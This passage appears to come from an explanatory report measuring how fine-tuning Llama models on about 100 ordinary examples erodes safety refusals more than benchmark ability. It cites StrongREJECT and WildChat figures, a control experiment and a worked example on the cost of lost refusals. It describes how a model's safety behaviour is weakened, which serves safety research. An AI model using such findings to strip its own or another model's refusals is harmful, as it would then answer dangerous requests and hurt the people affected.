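Seeds, judges and small samples can each shift a safety score by several points, so a gap of less than about ten points between safety and ability is weak evidence. Some measured losses are much larger. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with 100 ordinary examples, the rate of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose by 69 points to twelve times its original level, while the error rate on MMLU rose to 1.4 times its original level. Refusal declined more than MMLU performance on all four scales. A change in the judge could explain the whole rise in harmful answers only if it had started flagging nearly three quarters of the harmless ones.

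The loss also appears on other tests that are scored differently. After fine-tuning on the 100 ordinary examples, Guo and colleagues' Llama model with extra safety training resisted 47.0% of the requests in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, down from 90.5%. Its safety score on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, fell from 64.2 to 27.0.

The gap between safety and ability varies more with the choice of tests than the safety loss itself does. After the 100 examples, this model kept 52% of its StrongREJECT score and 42% of its WildChat score, compared with 58% of its above-chance score on MMLU and 95% on ARC-Easy. Safety therefore fell only slightly more than ability if StrongREJECT is compared with MMLU, but far more if WildChat is compared with ARC-Easy.

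A control experiment by Fraser and colleagues also points to a real effect. They trained the Llama model on the same questions as before, but with answers it had written itself. It then fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests than after training on the original answers. The test and the judge were the same, so their constant errors can't explain the difference. Seth and colleagues averaged refusals over seven tests, and 15 of their 16 fine-tuned models scored below their parent models, by 0.3 to 64.5 points.

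Even when a model loses the same share of its refusals and its exam accuracy, one loss can matter more than the other. If the models in the worked example each received 10,000 harmful requests, the parent would answer 200 of them and the derivative 1,200. On 10,000 exam questions, the derivative would make 600 more mistakes than its parent. The 1,000 extra answers to harmful requests could do much more damage than the 600 extra wrong exam answers, though this depends on what they contain, and a wrong answer about a drug dose can be dangerous too. A developer may therefore have good reason to worry more about the lost refusals.
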